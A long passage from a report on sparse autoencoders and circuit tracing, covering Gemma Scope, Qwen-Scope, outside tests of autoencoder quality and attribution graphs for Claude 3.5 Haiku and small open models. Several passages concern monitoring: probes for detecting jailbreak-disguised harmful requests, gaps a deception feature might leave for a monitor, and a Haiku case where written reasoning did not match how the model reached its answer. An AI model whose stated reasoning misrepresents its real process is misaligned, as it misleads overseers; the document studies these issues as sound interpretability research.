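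The researchers tested the autoencoders by replacing Gemma's real activations with reconstructions and measuring how much worse its predictions became. The residual stream autoencoders worsened predictions more than those for attention or MLP outputs, although they left a similar share of the variance unexplained. A small error in the residual stream can affect every later layer. Of the text collections tested, predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. A researcher who finds no feature for some concept in French text therefore can't conclude that Gemma lacks the concept.

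Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders trained on the base 9B model work on the chat version. On 1,024 replies written by the chat model, the base autoencoders harmed predictions almost as little as autoencoders trained on the chat model's own activations, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The researchers speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a base autoencoder could miss some of the features that matter most for studying how an assistant behaves.

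Outsiders can't recompute most of these scores exactly, even though they have the model and the autoencoders. The main evaluations used text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and the chat test used prompts from the training data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of Google's closed models. Outsiders can still replicate the measurements on the same model using public text.

### Transcoders did worse on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2

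Lieberum and colleagues also trained one set of transcoders, on every MLP in the 2B model. In the earlier paper *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small, and found that the transcoders were at least as good as autoencoders in sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the original model.

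On Gemma 2 the result was the reverse. With the same number of active features, transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs did. Lieberum and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may not cope as well as autoencoders with larger models or newer designs. Gemma 2, for example, has a gated type of MLP that GPT-2 small lacks.
- JumpReLU may help autoencoders more than it helps transcoders.
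- There may be a mistake in the code for Gemma's transcoders, or in the code for the autoencoders in the earlier study.
- Other details of training, such as the learning rate, may have favoured autoencoders this time.

The first explanation would be a fact about language models, but the others concern how two teams built their tools, so the reversal is only weak evidence that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 compute differently. Because both models are open, outsiders can try to find out which explanation is right, for example by training both kinds of tool on both models with the same code.

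*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later gave the transcoder a skip connection, which is a direct path from input to output, and tested it on Pythia 160M, a small open model. The new transcoders approximated the MLP better than plain ones, and their features were no harder to interpret. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less well than autoencoders, and the skip connection fixes this. Google DeepMind used the skip connection in its next release.

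### Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced the second release on 19 December. The release covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), making ten models in total. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explained that the team had by then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but still hoped the tools would be useful to others.

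Every layer of all ten models has autoencoders at the same three sites as before, along with transcoders for the MLP. The autoencoders at each site come in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider selection, with up to a million features in the residual stream.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes versions trained from different random starting points, for one combination of width and sparsity at these four layers. Outsiders can use these to check whether a feature recurs in a second training run without paying for that run themselves.

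Gemma Scope 2 handles chat models better than the 2024 release, which used ordinary pretraining documents placed inside the markers that surround a conversation. This time, the researchers took users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had Gemma 3 write the replies, and continued training the base autoencoders on these conversations. Starting from the base autoencoders saves computing power and lets researchers compare the same feature before and after the further training.

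They also changed the sparsity penalty. The old one simply grew with the number of active features, $L_0$. The new one aims for a target number, $L^*$:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L^*}\,(L_0 - L^*)^2$$

With a target of 50 active features and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 100 when 100 features are active, 4 when 60 are active and zero when 50 are active. The old penalty would still be 50 at the target, and would keep pushing the number of active features down. A second penalty discourages features that are active on a large share of tokens, since these tend to be harder to interpret.

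### Skip-transcoders, cross-layer tools and Matryoshka training

A skip-transcoder predicts an MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$ in two parts:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The first part is an ordinary transcoder. The second, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, handles the part of the MLP's computation that is linear in its input. Suppose an MLP doubles one number in its input and also adds 5 to it whenever the text is about football. A plain transcoder needs features for the doubling, and they will be active on almost every token. In a skip-transcoder, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can do the doubling, so the only feature needed is one for football. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is one large matrix without features to label, so the computation it does is harder to interpret.

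The release also includes crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on several layers at once. When a model spreads one concept over several layers, separate autoencoders for each layer may find only partial features, while a crosscoder can represent the concept as one feature. Each feature in Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones, because information in the model flows forward. All ten models have a crosscoder for the four selected layers.

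The cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs, predicting the outputs of all the MLPs from their inputs. It connects every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. To save time, the researchers initialized them with features from already trained single-layer tools, skipping near-duplicates in later layers.

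Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, addresses a flaw called absorption. An autoencoder might have one feature for animals and another for cats. Both should be active on a sentence about a cat, but the sparsity penalty is lower when only one is. The cat feature can therefore absorb the animal direction, leaving the animal feature inactive on cats. A researcher who used the animal feature to find all text about animals would then miss the text about cats.

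In Matryoshka training, the autoencoder must reconstruct each activation several times, first using only a small group of its features and then using larger groups that contain the smaller ones. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the reconstruction part of the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $m$ runs over a few sizes, up to the full width. The smallest group has no room for cats, dogs and horses separately, so it does best with a general animal feature that is also active on cats. McDougall and colleagues found that the earlier features in their autoencoders were indeed active more often than the later ones. The method has a cost of its own. When a group is too small, a feature may mix in parts of related concepts that have no feature yet, a problem that *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* calls hedging.

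### Cost and quality of the second release

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and training more than 1 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions. The technical paper does not include the storage or parameter totals and, unlike the 2024 report, does not express the computing power used as a share of a known training run.

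The paper presents its quality results mostly as plots, many of them for the 1B model. With a strong enough penalty on frequent features, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. Autoencoders that were wider or had more active features reconstructed better, without a significant effect on interpretability. The skip connection improved reconstruction in both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, but this comparison doesn't include autoencoders, so it doesn't explain the Gemma 2 result.

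The interpretability scores come from an automatic test, whereas the 2024 report also used human ratings. As in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, a language model explains each feature and then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. Here, it does so by sorting a shuffled list of texts. Features that were active less often scored slightly better.

The researchers compared transcoders by drawing attribution graphs and counting how many features it took to account for a given share of the influence on the model's answer. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones. The published curve is for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", which stops partway through an acronym.

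The plots for the 1B model are of limited help to someone studying Gemma 3 27B. But the 27B model and its autoencoders are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can measure the reconstruction error on the text they care about. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality, which is another reason the files are more valuable than the published scores.

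The release is also fairly easy to use. Users can load an autoencoder into SAELens, a common open-source library, with a few lines of code, and the team recommends particular widths and sparsity levels for different purposes. Users can also follow a tutorial notebook or explore the 27B chat model in a browser through Neuronpedia's *Examining Safety-Relevant Features and Circuits in Gemma 3*. The documentation has some minor errors, such as an example on Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model that describes the autoencoders as trained on the 270M base model.

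### What the releases leave out

Google has not released the text it trained Gemma on, and it trained the autoencoders for the base models on text from the same distribution. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the original training or trace a strange feature back to the documents that may have produced it. They can train new autoencoders on public text, but any difference from the official ones might come from the different training text.

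The larger gap is that Google has released no equivalent for Gemini, its closed flagship. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes the open models as "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models", which makes Gemma a natural open proxy. But Gemma and Gemini have different weights, so Gemma's autoencoders would not work on Gemini. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) mistakenly said that the tools were designed to interpret Gemini 3.

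Neither Gemma Scope nor Gemma Scope 2 is a paired release in the sense used here, because Google DeepMind did not publish a Gemini study alongside either one. One advantage is that the claims in both papers are about Gemma, so outsiders can test them directly. However, the releases contain no evidence on how similar Gemma and Gemini are internally.

### Alibaba's autoencoders for Qwen

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most capable open-weight models, released its own toolkit in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 sets of autoencoders for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The largest has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

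The Qwen team emphasises practical uses. In one case, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty reply and found one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the reply stayed in English. They also penalised such features during training to make language mixing less common. Both the model and the autoencoders are public, so outsiders can rerun the first experiment.

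| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3, all five sizes | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Versions | Base, plus three layers of one chat model | Base and chat | Six base, one chat |
| Sites for autoencoders | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Features per autoencoder | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
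| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer | None |
| Tools spanning several layers | None | Crosscoders for all, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | None |

Qwen-Scope has fewer kinds of tools, and its autoencoders were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud, compared with at least 4 billion for the first Gemma Scope. Alibaba took this text from its private pretraining data, so Qwen-Scope has the same limitation as Google's releases.

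Qwen-Scope has the advantage of covering models closer to its developer's best open one, though the Qwen3.5 family also includes an open model with 397 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model Qwen-Scope covers. Anyone with enough hardware can check whether a finding on the 27B or 35B model also holds for the 397B one. Only Google, or someone it grants access to, can make that check between Gemma and Gemini.

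### Which generation has official tools

Google's official tools do not cover Gemma 4, the current generation. Google's developer page for Gemma Scope lists the original release for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31B model scores 89.2% on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B.

The same report includes ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. In June 2026 Gemma 3 27B had 1366 points, Gemma 4 31B had 1451 and the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. As usually interpreted, these ratings mean that people would prefer Claude's reply to Gemma 3's about 69% of the time and to Gemma 4's about 58%. Gemma 4 is therefore the better stand-in for a frontier model. Unlike Gemma 3, it also has a thinking mode, in which it writes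 out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers who want to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal state therefore have good reason to prefer Gemma 4, but Google provides no autoencoders for it.

Others have started training autoencoders for Gemma 4. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, trained its own for a small Gemma 4 model because Google had not released one. Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) lists a set from May 2026 by Decode Research, including a Matryoshka autoencoder for one layer of the E4B model. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026), released in June, includes a wider autoencoder, with about 131,000 features, for layer 30 of the 31B model.

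Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* went further and released autoencoders for all 60 layers of the 31B model, each with 43,008 features. Claude and GPT-4o separately labelled 50 selected features in each layer, for a total of 3,000 out of about 2.6 million. The weights are also public, so others can examine the rest.

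## What tests of the released Gemma autoencoders found

Anyone can download Gemma Scope and the Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could check how well the autoencoders work. They began publishing tests in September 2024, and many of the results were disappointing. Google DeepMind's own team ran another test and then cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

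In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested autoencoders on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They then searched each Gemma Scope residual stream autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe. No autoencoder identified first letters as well as the probes did.

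One reason was absorption, the flaw that Matryoshka training is meant to reduce. In one layer 3 autoencoder, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 is active instead on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085 carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular), about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

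To test this causally, the researchers set features to zero on the word "short" and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

As with the animal and cat features described earlier, the sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose the activation for "short" is $s + t$, where $s$ represents "starts with S" and $t$ represents everything else about the word. An autoencoder with two features could divide the work in two ways:

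| | First feature | Second feature | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $s$ | $t$ | Both | $2\lambda$ |
| With absorption | $s$ | $s + t$ | Second only | $\lambda$ |

Both versions reconstruct "short" perfectly and have the same loss on every other S-word. The version with absorption has a loss that is lower by $\lambda$ each time "short" appears, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

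The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained themselves for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts a case only if the main feature is inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has copied the first letter to a later token.

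Spelling matters little for safety, but a feature for deception could have similar gaps, and someone using it to monitor a model would not know where they were.

### Do features help to detect concepts?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features help with a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20.

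The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Five baseline methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the activations directly. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

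With so many autoencoders and settings to choose from, some would beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a user who tries every method on validation data and keeps the best one. They checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the user's options improved the score on separate test data.

With plenty of balanced data, adding autoencoder probes to the user's options slightly lowered the average score. The user would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 datasets. The probes gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

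The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. This may be partly because Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English.

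These results conflict with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which reported a slight advantage for features. They had used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But after they gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. The Anthropic study had used a single dataset, which may have suited autoencoders by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they didn't have access to the dataset.

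In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they wanted autoencoders to win, but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

### Steering with Gemma's features

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

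$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignoring the question.

The study also tested how well each method detects concepts in text. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
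|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It steered better than the labelled feature overall but won only 59% of the direct comparisons.

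Poor labels explain much of the weak detection score. When the researchers chose features using examples instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The autoencoder therefore often had a suitable feature for detection that the researchers had not found using labels.

Templeton and colleagues had little success steering Claude 3 Sonnet with a difference of activations, but they used only a handful of examples. Wu and colleagues used 72 examples with each concept and 72 without it. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Claude to find out whether more examples would have helped there too.

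Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same family of released autoencoders to argue that AxBench had underrated them. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

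The gain came partly from better labels and partly from choosing good features, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The study shows that some Gemma Scope features steer well, but AxBench is a better guide to how well a typical labelled feature steers. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated AxBench's method on 100 random features and got largely consistent results. For most forums, the whole experiment ran within a day on a single server.

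### Google DeepMind's own test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their own negative results in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a probe that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

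An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single autoencoder features did much worse, and probes using about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

The autoencoders also discarded useful information. The researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations and compared them with probes trained on the originals. The probes' AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Outsiders can repeat this kind of test, but they can't recompute the exact scores because some test prompts came from an internal Google dataset.

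Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and known flaws such as absorption. The few clear successes seemed niche or contrived to them. They concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They then turned to other topics, including how training changes a model and how models reason in writing.

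Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online discussion of the post that the probing experiment did not really test autoencoders. Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not help a probe generalise, because a classifier that uses a few understandable concepts isn't necessarily more robust. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. In the post, the researchers concede part of Marks's point, writing that they were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe here.

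### The case for autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all concern concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. If you already know you want to detect basketball players, you can collect examples and train a probe. Autoencoders are more useful when you don't know what to look for, because they provide a long list of candidate concepts to search.

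One study looked for what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives they tried, including asking a language model directly.

Gaps like the one at "short" also matter less in this kind of work, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept themselves and test the hypothesis without the feature.

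The Gemma tests provide some support for this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the problem, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset. The fault was in the labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression could identify many of the same errors, but the researchers had first noticed the problem through the feature, and it is easier to show that a baseline can find an error once the error is known.

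It remains unclear how often autoencoders beat less resource-intensive ways of generating hypotheses. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one participant noted that some alternatives need only the model's text output, while an autoencoder requires a large upfront investment.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the flaws that remain

This distinction helps explain why Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after reducing its basic research. McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used autoencoders to study how models carry out complex tasks. Smith and colleagues had also said they would keep autoencoders in their toolkit.

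Gemma Scope 2 addresses several of the problems that earlier tests found. It uses Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues considered a substantial improvement in dealing with absorption. It also penalizes frequent features and adds further training on chat replies. Smith and colleagues had tried versions of both, and their penalty slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful features recur in different training runs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones.

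Standard scores may not reveal whether a new design is better. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and just as well on targeted edits to a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

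One of the variants was not entirely random, because each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within this limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was originally perpendicular to, so it can learn a good deal. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

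### Could outsiders have tested Claude or GPT-4 this way?

| Test | Reading activations | Changing activations | The developer's autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Probing on 113 datasets | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Steering in AxBench | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Detecting harmful intent | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Partly random autoencoders | Needed | Needed for one score | Not needed |

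Outsiders could not have run any of these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. They could have measured how well prompting steers either model, but not compared it with steering by the model's features. Golden Gate Claude offered a single feature at a fixed strength for a day, while AxBench used 500 concepts per layer.

The missing tests matter because the published comparisons for closed models used weaker baselines. Gao and colleagues showed that single GPT-4 features beat single numbers from the residual stream on their 61 classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used baselines that could draw on all the numbers at once, and Gemma's features failed to beat them. Only OpenAI can run this stronger comparison on GPT-4.

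Published criticism focuses on Gemma Scope partly because researchers can test it. The lack of similar criticism of Claude's autoencoders is not evidence that they are better. Absorption probably affects them too, since Anthropic also trained them with a sparsity penalty and concepts in any language model form hierarchies.

Tests of an open release can also show that a suspected flaw is small. Delisle and Tan showed that a few very large values can inflate reconstruction scores, and they checked Gemma Scope for the same problem. Correcting for it raised the unexplained variance from 22.6% to 23.8% in one layer 6 autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, and from 24.5% to 30.5% in one at layer 12. Both increases were far smaller than the one they found in their own autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B.

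## Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on small open models

The tests on Gemma mostly measured whether single features can detect or steer a concept. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for studying how features combine to produce an answer, which Ameisen and colleagues illustrated mostly with a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight closed model that Anthropic had released the previous October. In May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source version of the method, and researchers began looking in open models for the mechanisms found in Haiku.

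### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Google DeepMind later trained for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

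$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku had 30 million features.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test prompts were fairly hard ones that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

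To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the model's activations. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way.

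With these parts fixed, a feature's score (before JumpReLU applies its threshold) is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. The contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. A source feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them.

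In an example with invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature (strength 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for capitals (strength 3, weight 0.4) and 0.3 from an error term, for a score of 3.5. According to the graph, removing the Texas feature should lower the score to 1.5. The 0.3 remains unexplained because an error term doesn't correspond to any feature.

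Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model. They suppress a group of features, often by setting its strength below zero, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before seeing these results. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because in some layers their procedure guarantees that the features change as predicted.

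A graph shows the information that attention moves between tokens, but not why the model attends to one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. They present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but don't claim to know how common the mechanisms are.

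### Two findings in Haiku, and what Anthropic published

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

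The researchers also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms found using an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the new features had to be at six times their usual strength. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

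Anthropic published the two papers with an interactive viewer for the graphs and illustrated the features with texts from open datasets. To help others replicate the method, it also published advice on training transcoders, the details of the pruning procedure and the code for the viewer. Neuronpedia also hosts the Haiku graphs, as Lin reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

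Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights or its transcoder, so readers can't trace a new prompt or repeat an intervention. They can still follow any path through a published graph and judge whether a label fits.

### The open-source library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with guidance from researchers on the Haiku study. The first version supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The non-profit Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, where visitors could type a prompt for Gemma and get a graph within seconds. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

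The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) loads already trained transcoders, draws and prunes the graph, and lets users change features to test it. It does not train the transcoders, which is the compute-intensive part. For Gemma, it used the transcoders from Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope's autoencoders had scored better, but they can't replace an MLP in a graph because they don't imitate its computation.

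This was close to a paired release, although Gemma Scope's transcoders each cover a single layer, while those in the Haiku study covered all layers. Cross-layer transcoders for both open models followed in August 2025. The library paper reports support for models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later copy of the library, described on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, also supports OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

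### Which findings reappeared in open models

In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a follow-up, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own code, so a programming mistake at Anthropic is less likely to have produced the results.

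The two-step recall seen in Haiku also appeared clearly in Gemma 2 2B. On a prompt about Dallas, Gemma activated Texas features and then features promoting "Austin", though it also had a direct shortcut. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes interventions on a similar prompt. Suppressing the Texas features made Gemma answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento", as it had in Haiku. Anyone can now rerun the experiment on Neuronpedia.

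There is also some evidence of shared multilingual features. The follow-up includes a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing the French prompt about the opposite of "small". Separately, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models Spanish sentences that called for a particular noun. The models represented the coming noun with features that respond to the English word. This supports the idea that models share concepts between languages, but doesn't test how much Haiku shares between languages compared with a smaller model.

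Researchers have not been able to study some of Haiku's more complicated behaviour in small open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting". One Haiku case study examined written reasoning that did not match how the model reached its answer. Hanna and Ameisen could not study this in Qwen3 because models of 14 billion parameters or fewer perform poorly on such tasks. In some other graphs, error terms accounted for so much of the influence that researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

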